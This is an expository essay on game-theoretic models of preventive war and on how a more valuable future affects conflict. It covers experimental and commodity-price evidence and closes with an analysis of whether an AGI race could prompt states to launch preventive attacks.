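Suppose surveyors find oil under a province that two states both claim, but nobody can pump it for ten years. The discovery raises the value of what the two sides can divide in the future, but not of what they can divide today. V no longer multiplies everything, so it no longer cancels. The bad year in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model had a similar effect, except that it made the present less valuable instead of making the future more valuable.

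### Today's concessions and tomorrow's losses

In Fearon's model the stake is worth 1 in every period. Now let it be worth 1 today and μ in every later period, and let the one-off cost of war, c, stay as it was. A declining state that fights now expects

War now = (1 − r1) × [1 + μδ/(1 − δ)] − c

If it waits, it gets at most the whole of today's stake and, as before, only the value of a war from then on. So

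Best possible peace = 1 + μδ(1 − r2)/(1 − δ) − δc

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for war:

μδ(r2 − r1)/(1 − δ) > r1 + c(1 − δ)

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting, the fall in its odds applied to everything that comes later. The right side is what it gains by waiting. A war today would bring it 1 − r1 of today's stake on average, while its rival could give it the whole stake, which is r1 more. Waiting also delays the cost of war by one period, which saves c(1 − δ). When μ is 1, the inequality reduces to Fearon's condition.

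Take δ = 0.5, r1 = 0.4, r2 = 0.6 and c = 0.5.

| Later stake (μ) | Loss from waiting | Gain from waiting | War now | Best possible peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.15 | peace |
| 3.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.05 | 2.05 | no preference |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.65 | 6.10 | 4.75 | war |

War begins once μ exceeds 3.25. The declining state loses more by waiting as the future becomes more valuable, but the rising state can compensate it only out of the present, which has not become more valuable. If today's stake and the cost of war had also risen tenfold, war would be worth 7.0 to the declining state and peace 11.5, so it would stay at peace.

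Promising the declining state half of the oil wouldn't help, because the rising state couldn't commit to keeping the promise. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas 2009) attributes war in Fearon's model ultimately to the limit on what one side can hand over. A concession that the rising state could never reverse would relax that limit, since the concession's value would also grow with μ.

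Without a shift in power, μ has no effect here, because the left side is zero when r2 = r1. With even a small shift, a large enough μ leads to war. For example, if the rival's chance of winning rises from 40% to 41%, war begins when μ exceeds 65.

That conclusion depends on the cost of war, c, staying fixed. If c grows in step with the later stake, perhaps because the fighting would wreck the oil field, the state in the table never attacks, whatever μ is. If c grew the same way but started at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the state would attack once μ passed 8.

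#### Growth in every period

The value of the future can also rise steadily. If the stake grows by a factor G each period while c stays fixed, Fearon's condition becomes

δG·r2 − r1 > c(1 − δ)(1 − δG)

If the stake grows by a factor of G each period, G multiplies the discount factor δ in every term that involves the stake, so expecting growth has much the same effect as being more patient. (The sums of future payoffs are finite only while δG is below 1.) In Tingley's peaceful case, where δ = 0.3, the declining state accepted a deal. It would fight if the stake grew by more than about 75% each period.

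### War between equals

Two equally strong states may also fight over a valuable future, even if neither expects to decline. Their reasoning is similar to that behind preventive war, because each side fights now to avoid a peace it expects to be expensive, but this is not preventive war in the strict sense.

Skaperdas (2008) gives an example in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars*. Two adversaries divide a surplus of 50 in each of two periods, and each has to spend 10 per period on guns. If they settle, each gets 25 and keeps 15 after spending on guns. War would destroy 10 of the surplus and give each side an even chance of winning the remaining 40, so each could expect 10 after spending on guns. In a single period, then, both prefer to settle.

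The loser of a war in the first period is gone by the second, so the winner has the whole 50 and needs no guns. An even chance of that is worth 25, compared with 15 from a second settlement. Over two periods, war is worth 10 + 25δ to each side and settlement 15 + 15δ, so both prefer war if δ is above 1/2. If the amounts in the second period are μ times as large, both prefer war if δμ is above 1/2.

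#### The model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) give the fuller version of the argument in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. In their model, both sides know everything about each other, and both would gain in the short run by settling.

Each side divides its resources between arms and production, then the two settle or fight over the combined output. If they fight, a fraction φ of the output survives (φ = 1 − d in the earlier notation), the winner takes all of it, and the loser drops out for good. If they settle, each gets what it could expect from a war plus half of what the war would have destroyed. Each side's resources in the second period are γ times what it received in the first. This γ is a growth factor, unrelated to the earlier γ that measured diminishing marginal utility.

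After a settlement both sides have to arm again, whereas the winner of a war has no one left to arm against. Suppose each side has resources R in the second period and spends G on arms. One more unit of arms raises a side's share of the combined output by φ/(4G). That output is 2(R − G), so the larger share is worth φ(R − G)/(2G). The extra unit of arms also reduces output by one unit, and the side loses the half it would have received. Setting the gain equal to this loss gives G = φR/(1 + φ), which leaves each side with R/(1 + φ).

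Now let X be the output that each side has produced in the first period after paying for its arms.

Settlement = X + γX/(1 + φ)

War = ½ × 2φX + ½ × 2φγX = φ(1 + γ)X

X cancels, and both sides prefer war if

φ(1 + γ) > 1 + γ/(1 + φ)

For example, let X be 50 and suppose war destroys 20%. With γ = 1, a settlement is worth 50 now and 27.8 later, or 77.8 in total. War gives an even chance of getting 80 both now and later, which is worth 80 on average, so they fight. With γ = 0.5, a settlement is worth 63.9 and war is worth 60, so they don't fight.

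| Growth factor (γ) | Most destruction that still leaves war preferable |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 10 | 36% |
| without limit | 38% |

When γ = 0, the second period is worth nothing, so any amount of destruction, however small, is enough to keep the peace. If the two sides discount the second period by δ, δγ replaces γ, so patience and growth again have the same effect.

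The condition depends on how large the second period is compared with the first, not on the resources the two sides start with. Two states that are both a thousand times richer make the same choice, as in the running example. A leader who learns that the next period is worth ten times as much may have a new reason to fight, but not if the present is also worth ten times as much.

### Why the tolerated destruction has a ceiling

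In the last row of the table, even an enormous future doesn't justify a war that destroys 40% of today's output. Such a war also leaves the winner with 40% less to grow from, so the loss grows along with the future.

When γ is very large, the first period hardly matters. In the second period, a side that fought has lost, on average, a fraction 1 − φ of its resources to destruction, while a side that settled loses a fraction φ/(1 + φ) to arms. The two fractions are equal, at 38.2%, when φ is about 0.618. In this model, war benefits two equal sides only by ending arming, so they won't accept more destruction than arming would have used up.

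In Skaperdas's smaller example, the damage doesn't carry over and there is no such ceiling. The winner gets the second period's surplus intact, so if δμ is above 2.5, both sides prefer war even if it destroys the first period's entire surplus.

#### Who gets the gains from peace

The ceiling also depends on how the two sides bargain. Because they split the surplus from peace, each gains half of what war would have destroyed, so the gain grows as war becomes more destructive. They also arm less, because the division then depends less on arms. Each side would spend half its resources on arms if war did no damage, but only a third if war destroyed half of everything.

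In Fearon's model, the declining state gets none of that surplus later. To compare the two rules, suppose that war destroys a fraction d of the stake in every period, as Powell assumes, instead of causing a fixed loss c. When μ is large, the declining state in effect compares (1 − d)(1 − r1), its share if it fights now, with (1 − d)(1 − r2), the share its rival will concede later. The factor 1 − d appears on both sides because a more destructive war makes fighting less attractive but also lowers what the rival has to offer to prevent it. The declining state therefore bears the loss from destruction whether or not war happens.

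If the two states instead split the surplus in later periods, the declining state expects an extra d/2 from peace, which does not cancel out. The table uses the same δ and odds as before.

| Later stake (μ) | Destruction tolerated if the rising state takes the surplus | Destruction tolerated if the two split it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 5 | 38% | 15% |
| 10 | 62% | 21% |
| 100 | 95% | 28% |
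| without limit | approaches 100% | 29% |

If the two states split the surplus equally, the declining state won't attack at any μ unless d/(1 − d) is less than twice the shift in power. Under Powell's rule, the declining state makes the offers and so keeps the whole surplus. It then won't attack unless d/(1 − d) is less than the shift itself, which means d must be below about 17% here.

It is hard to believe that a state would accept 95% destruction for the sake of the remaining 5%. The result comes from assuming that the rising state will bargain as ruthlessly as possible and that the declining state is certain of this. If the declining state expects its rival to share any of the gains from peace, there is again a limit to the destruction it would accept, and the more it expects the rival to share, the lower that limit is.

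#### How decisive arms are

The survey *Economics of Conflict* contains a variant in which the two sides fight over a shared resource of the same size in both periods. War is preferable if

φ > (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δm/2)

where m is again how much weapons matter to the outcome. With δ = 1, the sides tolerate 20% destruction if m is 1, but only 11% if m is 0.5. If arms are less decisive, each side buys fewer of them in peacetime and has less to gain from getting rid of its rival. Making the second period larger raises the tolerance here too, up to 33% when m is 1 and 20% when m is 0.5. A technology that makes the future richer could therefore make war more or less likely through its effect on weapons, quite apart from its effect on the value of the future.

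### Growth, starting resources and trade

An earlier model gives a different answer about starting resources. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) find that waste from conflict rises with the weight on the future, with growth, with the effectiveness of fighting and with the resources that the two sides have at the start, so scale matters in that model as well as timing.

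The likely reason is the contest function. According to Hausken (2008), *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future*, their model uses the difference form, under which arming is worthwhile only when the prize is large enough. Hausken also reports that nobody arms in their model if growth is below a certain level, which fits this explanation.

Hausken's own model reverses their main result. In it, two sides produce different goods and can both trade with and raid each other. When the future becomes more valuable, the two sides raid and defend less in the first period and trade more, because whatever they spend on fighting leaves them with less in the second. The share of potential welfare lost to conflict doesn't change.

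Hausken credits trade with the reversal, but he also changed other things. He uses the ratio form instead of the difference form, and he makes a side's resources in the second period depend on what it produced in the first, not on what it seized. The second change removes the reason for fighting in the earlier models, where raiding made a side stronger later. Hausken does say the results are qualitatively similar when later resources depend on a side's overall payoff, but he omits the details.

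Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022) also find that gains from trade can reduce arming and make peace more stable, depending on how destructive war is, how patient the two sides are and how resources are divided between them. When the gains from trade are small, peace may still hold, but only if one side is much richer than the other.

### Axelrod's argument for a long future

This seems to contradict the political scientist Robert Axelrod's familiar 1984 argument that cooperation becomes easier when people expect to deal with each other for a long time. He called this a long "shadow of the future." Someone who cheats today gains once but loses the other side's cooperation for the rest of the relationship.

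Suppose two states have an arms treaty. In each period, both states get 3 if they both keep it and 1 if they both break it. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If any cheating ends the treaty for good, keeping it is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The treaty survives if δ is at least 1/2. If the amounts grow by a factor G each period, it survives if δG is at least 1/2.

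With δ = 0.3, the treaty holds only if the amounts grow by at least 67% a period. In Fearon's model, with the same δ and Tingley's odds, growth of more than 75% a period leads to war. Growth of 80% a period can therefore make a treaty hold in one situation and make an attack worthwhile in the other. A single jump in the value of all later periods would not make the treaty hold, because a state with δ = 0.3 would cheat once the amounts stopped growing.

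The two results differ because the victim survives in only one of them. In the treaty example, a state that has been cheated can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation makes a long future valuable to a would-be cheat. Dal Bó reports in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that a longer expected future significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour in laboratory games with this structure. Fearon explains that this fails for his two gunslingers because a policy of cooperating only as long as the other side does is useless to someone who has been shot in the back, however long the future might have been.

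McBride and Skaperdas state two conditions under which a more important future makes conflict more likely. The first is that the two sides cannot sign binding long-term contracts about arms, although they can reach short-term settlements backed by the arms they have. The second is that fighting changes their later relative strength in a way that settling does not, which can happen even if the loser survives. For instance, a firm that wins a lawsuit in court strengthens its legal position against later challenges, while a firm that settles may invite more people to sue it. The firm might then go to court even if settling that one case would be cheaper.

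McBride and Skaperdas say they are not refuting the general theory of repeated games. If the loser can still punish the winner, there may be one equilibrium in which threats keep both sides disarmed and another in which they fight. McBride and Skaperdas expect fighting to be more likely, because disarmament requires complicated strategies and often punishments that both sides would rather call off when the time came. This seems the weaker part of their argument. Governments can talk to each other and write treaties, so complexity may be less of an obstacle for them than for strangers.

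#### Wars that went on after the uncertainty was gone

McBride and Skaperdas's historical cases are mostly about why wars continue. By the time the First World War had settled into trench warfare, both sides knew much about each other's strength and the losses from fighting, but they didn't make peace. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that each side kept fighting for a chance of lasting dominance. They see the same motive in the Allies' refusal to accept anything short of a crushing victory in the Second World War, when the United States turned down the advantageous peace that Japan was seeking. They also point to civil wars, which last more than seven years on average, long enough for both sides to learn each other's strength.

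The cases fit the theory but can't test it, because nobody can observe how much the same leaders would have fought for a less valuable future. Leaders may also continue a costly war because a compromise would end their careers. Skaperdas adds that many participants in ethnic conflicts seem to care little about their own welfare and a great deal about future generations of their group. If so, they are among the people who value the future most, and their readiness to fight fits his model.

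A more valuable future may also affect whether the two sides build institutions that could settle their disputes, such as courts or constitutions. Skaperdas cites a 2002 paper he wrote with Garance Genicot, in which people who value the future more are more likely to invest in such institutions, which improve the chance of compromise. When he wrote in 2008, nobody had studied how this effect combines with the greater temptation to fight.

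## What do experiments and data on conflict show?

Laboratory experiments can vary how much the future matters to players while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with historical wars. Two experiments that did this both found more fighting when the future mattered more.

### Turning down a generous offer

Tingley turned Fearon's model into a game for 72 students. The computer paired players anonymously, and player A, the rising state, offered player B a share of one point. If B refused, each lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided who got every point from then on. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% at first and 70% later. After each period the match continued with probability δ, which was 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the other half.

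Each point was worth $1. The students sat in groups of 12, and each played all 11 others, then repeated the series. Tingley paid them for one of the two series, picked at random. Including $10 for showing up, they earned $24 on average when δ was 0.7 and $17 when it was 0.3.

With these numbers, Fearon's model predicts that B will refuse every first offer when δ is 0.7 and accept 0.73 when δ is 0.3. The table gives the percentage of first offers that B refused.

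| First offer | First series, δ = 0.3 | First series, δ = 0.7 | Second series, δ = 0.3 | Second series, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| 0.5 or more | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| 0.7 or more | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

The top row is weak evidence. There is no gap in the first series, and a gap as large as the 12 points in the second would arise by chance about 8% of the time if δ made no difference. But that row includes low offers, which players almost always refused under either δ. Offers of 0.7 or more are the ones that test the theory. For these, the gap in the second series is 26 points, and one that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

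The players' choices were still far from the theory's predictions, which are close to 0% and 100% in the bottom row. This may be partly because some mistakes cost little. Suppose A offers 0.8 and later concedes only the minimum. With δ = 0.3, accepting is worth 0.87 points to B and refusing is worth 0.80, so a wrong refusal costs 7 cents. With δ = 0.7, accepting is worth 1.36 and refusing 2.13, so a wrong acceptance costs 77 cents. It is harder to explain why players accepted 39% of the generous offers when δ = 0.7. They may have expected A to keep sharing after becoming stronger, and a declining state that expects this has less reason to fight.

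Experience brought the players somewhat closer to the theory. The average offer with δ = 0.3 rose from 0.56 in the first series to 0.63 in the second. Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 game with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, though the uncertainty range includes no effect. The lecture could have made them more accommodating instead, because it used the prisoner's dilemma, in which a long future helps cooperation.

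Every player in the experiment faced the same shift in power, from 30% to 70%, so we can't tell from the results how much of the fighting came from fear of decline. A comparison group with constant odds would have helped, because in theory its players should never fight, however long the future is.

### Splitting the points or flipping a coin

McBride and Skaperdas tested war between equals, in which each side fights to escape the cost of staying armed. Their 72 subjects were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions of 24. In each round of a match, two players had 100 points to divide, and each chose "split" or "flip". If both chose to split, each got 50 points and paid a 30-point fee representing arms, leaving 20. If either chose to flip, a fair coin decided who got all 100. In that round both players still paid the arms fee, and the winner paid another 30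 for the damage. In later rounds the winner got 100 with no fees, and the loser got nothing.

The players chose once, at the start of each match, and that choice applied to all later rounds. After each round, the computer continued the match with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which McBride and Skaperdas announced beforehand. They also gave every player a starting balance so that nobody would go bankrupt and gamble out of desperation.

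| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Players who chose to flip | Matches that ended in a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Matches ended in a split less often than players chose to split, because either player could force a flip. With no second round, almost three-quarters of players wanted to split, but only half of the matches ended that way.

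The share of players who flipped rose most when the chance of another round went from 0 to 0.5. Flipping becomes better than splitting once that chance exceeds one in three. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplies the advantage of flipping by five, from 15 points to 75, but the share who flipped barely changed. The order of play may partly explain this. In the one session where the chance of another round only increased, the share who flipped rose from 22% to 51% to 73%. In the session that ran in the opposite order, the shares at 0.5 and 0.75 were 59% and 57%.

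Players varied a lot. Thirty-nine of the 72 flipped more often at both of the higher probabilities than at zero, as the theory predicts. Five never flipped, three always did, and four flipped most often at zero. Afterwards, 52 players said that a longer expected match had made them more willing to flip and gave a reason. Two-thirds of them had played that way, compared with four of the other 20. McBride and Skaperdas take this as a sign that players who understood the game followed its logic, but they admit that the question may have suggested the answer.

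### What the experiments left alone

Both experiments made the future longer without changing the present, which matches the case of a future that grows on its own, not the case where all payoffs are multiplied. In Tingley's game, raising δ from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the two players' combined cost of fighting from 28% of the expected total to 12%. In the coin game, the expected total rises from 100 points to 400, so the 30 points of damage fall from 30% of the total to 7.5%.

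The coin game also shows how much depends on what else grows. These are the expected points for each player when the chance of another round is 0.75.

| What becomes ten times larger | Split | Flip | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 155 | flip |
| The points and both fees | 800 | 1,550 | flip |
| The points only | 1,880 | 1,955 | flip |
| The points and the damage, but not the cost of arms | 1,880 | 1,820 | split |

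The second row shows scale invariance. In the third row, flipping stays ahead by the same 75 points as in the first, which is a large advantage in a game worth 80 but a trivial one in a game worth 1,880. In the last row, a larger prize makes peace the better choice, because the players flip to stop paying for arms, and that saving becomes small next to the damage. McBride and Skaperdas's theoretical model gives the same result as long as the cost of arms is fixed. When the two sides can choose how much to spend, arms spending grows in proportion to the prize, and the size of the prize no longer affects whether war is the better choice.

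To test scale invariance directly, experimenters would have to pay, say, ten dollars per point instead of one. Even that test would be imperfect, because the students' savings wouldn't grow with the payoffs. A student who would flip a coin for $4 may well refuse to flip one for $400, just as a state with a fixed amount of safe wealth becomes more cautious as the contested part grows. An increase in the split rate would then be as much evidence about the students' savings as about the theory.

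Students in a laboratory may not behave like heads of government. Tingley knew of no reason why leaders would respond to δ in the opposite direction, and he suspected that people with more experience of shifting power would behave more as the theory predicts. Both experiments used neutral wording, so nobody had to decide to kill anyone. That probably removed some of the strongest reasons real leaders have for holding back from war.

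### How much do real leaders care about the future?

Tingley studied time horizons in the laboratory because they are so hard to measure anywhere else. He quotes several scholars of preventive war who call time horizons important but say they can't observe them.

The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, for example, argued both for and against preventive war, so it is hard to infer from his record a stable weight on the future. According to the political scientist Jack Levy, whom Tingley cites, Bismarck once argued that no government that thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment. He later said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death."

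Some researchers have tried to measure indirectly how much states value the future. Tingley describes a 2009 study by David Bearce and two co-authors, which assumes that the future matters more to a pair of states if their economies grow faster, if they belong to more of the same international organisations, and if elections are further off. Including growth makes sense because growth and patience have much the same effect in Fearon's model. But fast growth also pays for weapons and can shift the balance of power, so if fast-growing states fought more, we wouldn't know whether the cause was a more valuable future, more weapons or a shift in power. Tingley doubts that such measures capture only how much states value the future.

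### Coffee and oil

The field evidence most likely to show cause and effect concerns the current value of what people produce, and most of it comes from civil wars. World prices for coffee, oil and other commodities usually change for reasons that have little to do with any one producing region, so researchers can treat a price change as a natural experiment on that region.

In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, the effect of a higher price depends on whether it adds more to the prize or to wages. Suppose people in a region earn wages of 50 a year and the government collects 80 a year from the region's oil. If the people rebel, they lose a year's wages and have an even chance of taking a year's oil revenue.

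| Change | Wages given up | Oil revenue | Expected gain from rebelling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 | 40 | peace |
| Everything doubles | 100 | 160 | 80 | peace |
| Oil revenue rises by 40 | 50 | 120 | 60 | war |
| Wages rise by 40 | 90 | 80 | 40 | peace |

Doubling everything adds 130 to the region's value but doesn't change the choice of whether to rebel. Adding only 40 starts a war if it all goes to oil, but makes rebellion much less attractive if it all goes to wages.

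In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas found that when coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence in Colombia's civil war increased more in the municipalities that grew the most coffee. They attribute this to lower wages, which made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. When oil prices rose, conflict increased more in the oil region, because local governments had more revenue to steal.

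#### Forty-six natural experiments

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, checked whether this pattern holds elsewhere. They started with 3,346 records, kept 46 studies that used changes in world prices in this way, and could put the results of 37 on a common scale. The effect in the table is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, that follows a price rise of one standard deviation.

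| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average effect on conflict | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural goods | 45 | −0.021 | 0.001 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | 0.003 |
| Artisanal minerals (dug with simple tools) | 16 | +0.004 | 0.002 |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| All types, weighted equally | 88 | −0.001 | 0.004 |

These small numbers can represent large changes in violence. Coffee prices rose by 190% between 1993 and 1998, and Blair and colleagues calculate that, given the agricultural effect, this rise would imply 55% fewer attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia.

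The agricultural estimate is less certain than its small standard error suggests. When Blair and colleagues allow the true effect to vary between studies, the average shrinks to −0.009 and is no longer clearly different from zero. Some of the exceptions fit the theory. Wheat farming in Afghanistan is relatively capital-intensive, for example, and higher banana prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations. But researchers offered these explanations after seeing the results, and in most of the studies they inferred how much labour a crop needs from the type of commodity instead of measuring it.

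Artisanal minerals help test the wage explanation. Digging for diamonds in a riverbed takes a lot of labour and little else, so higher prices should raise the income miners give up by fighting, but conflict increases anyway. Diamonds are small and valuable, and an armed group can easily take over the places where people dig for them. Commercial minerals need expensive equipment and are harder to steal, and their price seems to have no effect on conflict, although there are only four estimates.

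Oil also varies in how easy it is to seize. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022) compared countries with mostly onshore oil and countries with mostly offshore oil. According to Ciccone (2025), *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, they found that higher oil prices escalated conflict in the onshore group and reduced it in the offshore group. A likely reason is that rebels can attack a pipeline or occupy an oil town but can't do much with an offshore platform, while the government collects revenue from both kinds of oil and can spend it on soldiers or on buying off opponents.

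The average of about zero in the bottom row does not confirm scale invariance. It gives equal weight to commodities whose effects point in opposite directions, and a different weighting would give a different average. Also, the value of everything did not rise by the same proportion in any of these regions.

### Do prices start wars?

In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether a new conflict began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars shorter and less deadly, though only weakly. They regard this as evidence against the idea that people rebel to capture a richer state, because if that were a strong motive, high prices should start wars.

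Earlier studies disagreed about whether rising prices led to more wars or fewer. The working-paper version of Bazzi and Blattman's *Economic Shocks and Conflict* shows that these results change with the definition of conflict, the countries included and the statistical model. Bazzi and Blattman also worry that researchers rarely publish a finding of no effect. Blair and colleagues looked for signs of this bias in the 46 studies they reviewed and found none. They also point out that the best-known finding of no effect, by Bazzi and Blattman, was published.

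The working paper also gives a third explanation for why wars become less deadly when prices rise. Governments with more revenue may be better at suppressing rebels or bargaining with them. If so, higher prices increase both the value of what rebels could seize and the strength of the government defending it, and whether rebellion becomes more attractive depends on which grows faster.

#### Ciccone's re-estimates

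Ciccone reanalyzed the same data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and got a different result for agricultural goods. The disagreement is about how to combine the prices of a country's exports into a single index. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each commodity by its share of exports two to four years earlier, so their weights changed over time. Ciccone objects that such an index changes when export quantities change, even if prices don't. Unrest before a civil war may disrupt exports, and the index would then partly reflect that unrest. Ciccone therefore kept each country's weights fixed.

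With fixed weights, higher agricultural prices make civil war less likely. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation, or roughly 20% over three years, lowers the yearly chance that a civil war begins by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, about 30% of the usual risk. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, the corresponding three-year reduction is about 1.6 points, compared with a usual risk of 2.6%.

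The two methods disagree less than this might suggest. For sub-Saharan Africa over the full period, the estimate with changing weights is −0.015, with a standard error of 0.014. With fixed weights it is between −0.041 and −0.047, with a standard error of about 0.02. Both methods estimate that higher prices reduce the risk of war, but they differ on how much. Ciccone's argument for fixed weights is the better one, and economists were using them long before this dispute, so he didn't invent them to get a result. But many of his estimates only just pass the usual tests of statistical significance. When he uses only the price of each country's main agricultural export, the effect over the full period is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. His results therefore also support Bazzi and Blattman's warning that the answer can depend on choices that look minor.

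He finds little effect for other commodities. But he combines oil, gas and all minerals into one index, and Blair and colleagues' results suggest that this mixes commodities that cause conflict with others that don't.

McGuirk and Burke (2020), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, argue that higher food prices give farmers more to lose by becoming soldiers but make people who buy most of their food poorer, so some of them take food from others. Surveys on theft and on violence against commercial farmers and traders support this. In regions that grow no crops, higher food prices led to more conflict. Averaging the two groups together underestimates both effects.

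### How far the price evidence reaches

To isolate the effect of a price change, these studies compare places where the price matters with places where it doesn't in the same year. This makes them credible, but it also removes the effect of anything that happens everywhere at once, including growth in the value of the whole world's wealth. If doubling the value of everything made every country more warlike, or more peaceful, these studies would not detect it.

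These studies are also mostly about the present. A good coffee harvest at a high price raises what a farmer would give up by joining a rebellion this year, but it may do little to the value of controlling the region in ten years' time. This is the reverse of the bad year in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, and it makes war less likely for the same reason. A more valuable future with an unchanged present is the opposite case, so we can't infer that it would reduce conflict from the finding that higher crop prices do. Blair and colleagues note that the studies look at almost immediate effects and can't measure slower processes.

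The price changes are also small compared with the growth Drexler has in mind. The typical change in Ciccone's study is about 20%. Coffee prices roughly tripled in the 1990s, but coffee is only one crop. The data include no increase close to a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and limits on how much a war can destroy or how much there is to win might only begin to matter at that scale.

Civil wars may also work differently from wars between states. Wages affect a rebel group directly because it has to recruit people who could take other work, such as picking coffee. A government can conscript soldiers or pay them out of taxes, and its leaders rarely give up their own income in a war. Higher wages would therefore restrain a state less than a rebel group. Blair and colleagues left out the smaller number of studies on disputes between states.

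The biggest problem with applying these studies to preventive war is that none of them measures how either side expected its own strength to change. Suppose the price of oil rises and fighting breaks out around the wells. The rebels may have wanted the oil. But they may also have expected the government to spend the money on its army and attacked before it could, which would make it a preventive war. Either motive would lead to more conflict when oil prices rise, so we can't tell from price data which one caused the fighting.

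## What do studies of an AI race assume about the cost and the prize of war?

Researchers who study advanced AI consider changes far larger than a coffee boom, and some worry that the United States or China might attack to stop the other from developing it first. Few write down a formula for that choice, but each assumes something about how large the prize is, how much an attack destroys and how far the odds shift.

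*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states into preventive war. The study, published by the American research organisation RAND, also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Based on three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

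The newsletter Import AI (2025) lists the four variables in RAND's framework. Each has a rough counterpart in the running example.

| RAND's variable | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | The rise in the rival's chance of winning, from r1 to r2 |
| How well each kind of preventive attack works | The attacker's chance of winning now, p |
| What each kind of attack costs | The destruction fraction d and the fixed cost K |
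| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | The peace share s, which is low if peace won't last |

Total value, V, is not on the list, but RAND does consider beliefs about growth. It finds, in a passage quoted by Import AI, that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops AGI first.

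The model where only the future grows shows why the two beliefs are dangerous together. With the same numbers as before, the declining state attacks if μ × (r2 − 0.4) is more than 0.65, where μ is again the ratio of the later stake to today's.

| Later stake (μ) | Rival's later chance stays at 40% | Rises to 45% | Rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | peace | peace | peace |
| 10 | peace | peace | war |
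| 1,000 | peace | war | war |

Neither growth nor a shift in power causes a war here on its own, but a five-point shift in power is enough to cause one when the future is worth a thousand times the present. This again assumes that the cost of war stays fixed.

RAND finds that a monopolist is the likelier attacker. This may be because a state that already has AGI could probably disable a rival's project at little cost to itself, while a state that is behind would have to attack someone who may soon be much stronger. Import AI points out that government advisers who convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make them readier to attack.

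### Lost wealth or lost survival

In most of the calculations so far, the declining state feared ending up with a smaller share. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that it has more to fear. The paper argues that a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. If the rival loses control, everyone could die. If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" that upends the nuclear balance and leaves other states at its mercy. The paper compares the sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

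Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are also concerned with survival. They use "trampling" for the possibility that the United States would use an AI-enabled advantage to end another country's existence. A government that feared this might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Burdette and Demelash's concern falls between lost wealth and lost survival. The state in their account fears "predation by a hostile rival", which could mean anything from lost influence to conquest.

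If a government cares only about survival, V doesn't affect its choice, because survival doesn't scale with wealth. Patell and Guest name three things a foreign government may doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to trample others. A government might put their probabilities at 40%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Its chance of being trampled is then 6%. If a preventive attack carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would destroy the country, attacking looks safer. If the United States could persuade it that the third probability is 15%, the chance of being trampled would fall to 3% and the attack would look more dangerous than waiting.

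This is why Patell and Guest think reassurance is worth trying even though no promise could be completely convincing. Reassurance only has to move the rival below the point at which it would attack. The rival may also expect the American lead to be temporary, and then reassurance has to hold only until the rival catches up.

The calculation depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, which Patell and Guest say is not at all clear. The country that held it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. Experts in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, also disagree about whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If nuclear deterrence survives, a state that loses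 the race still exists but stands to lose wealth and influence, and the choice again depends on the four fractions.

### How cheap is sabotage?

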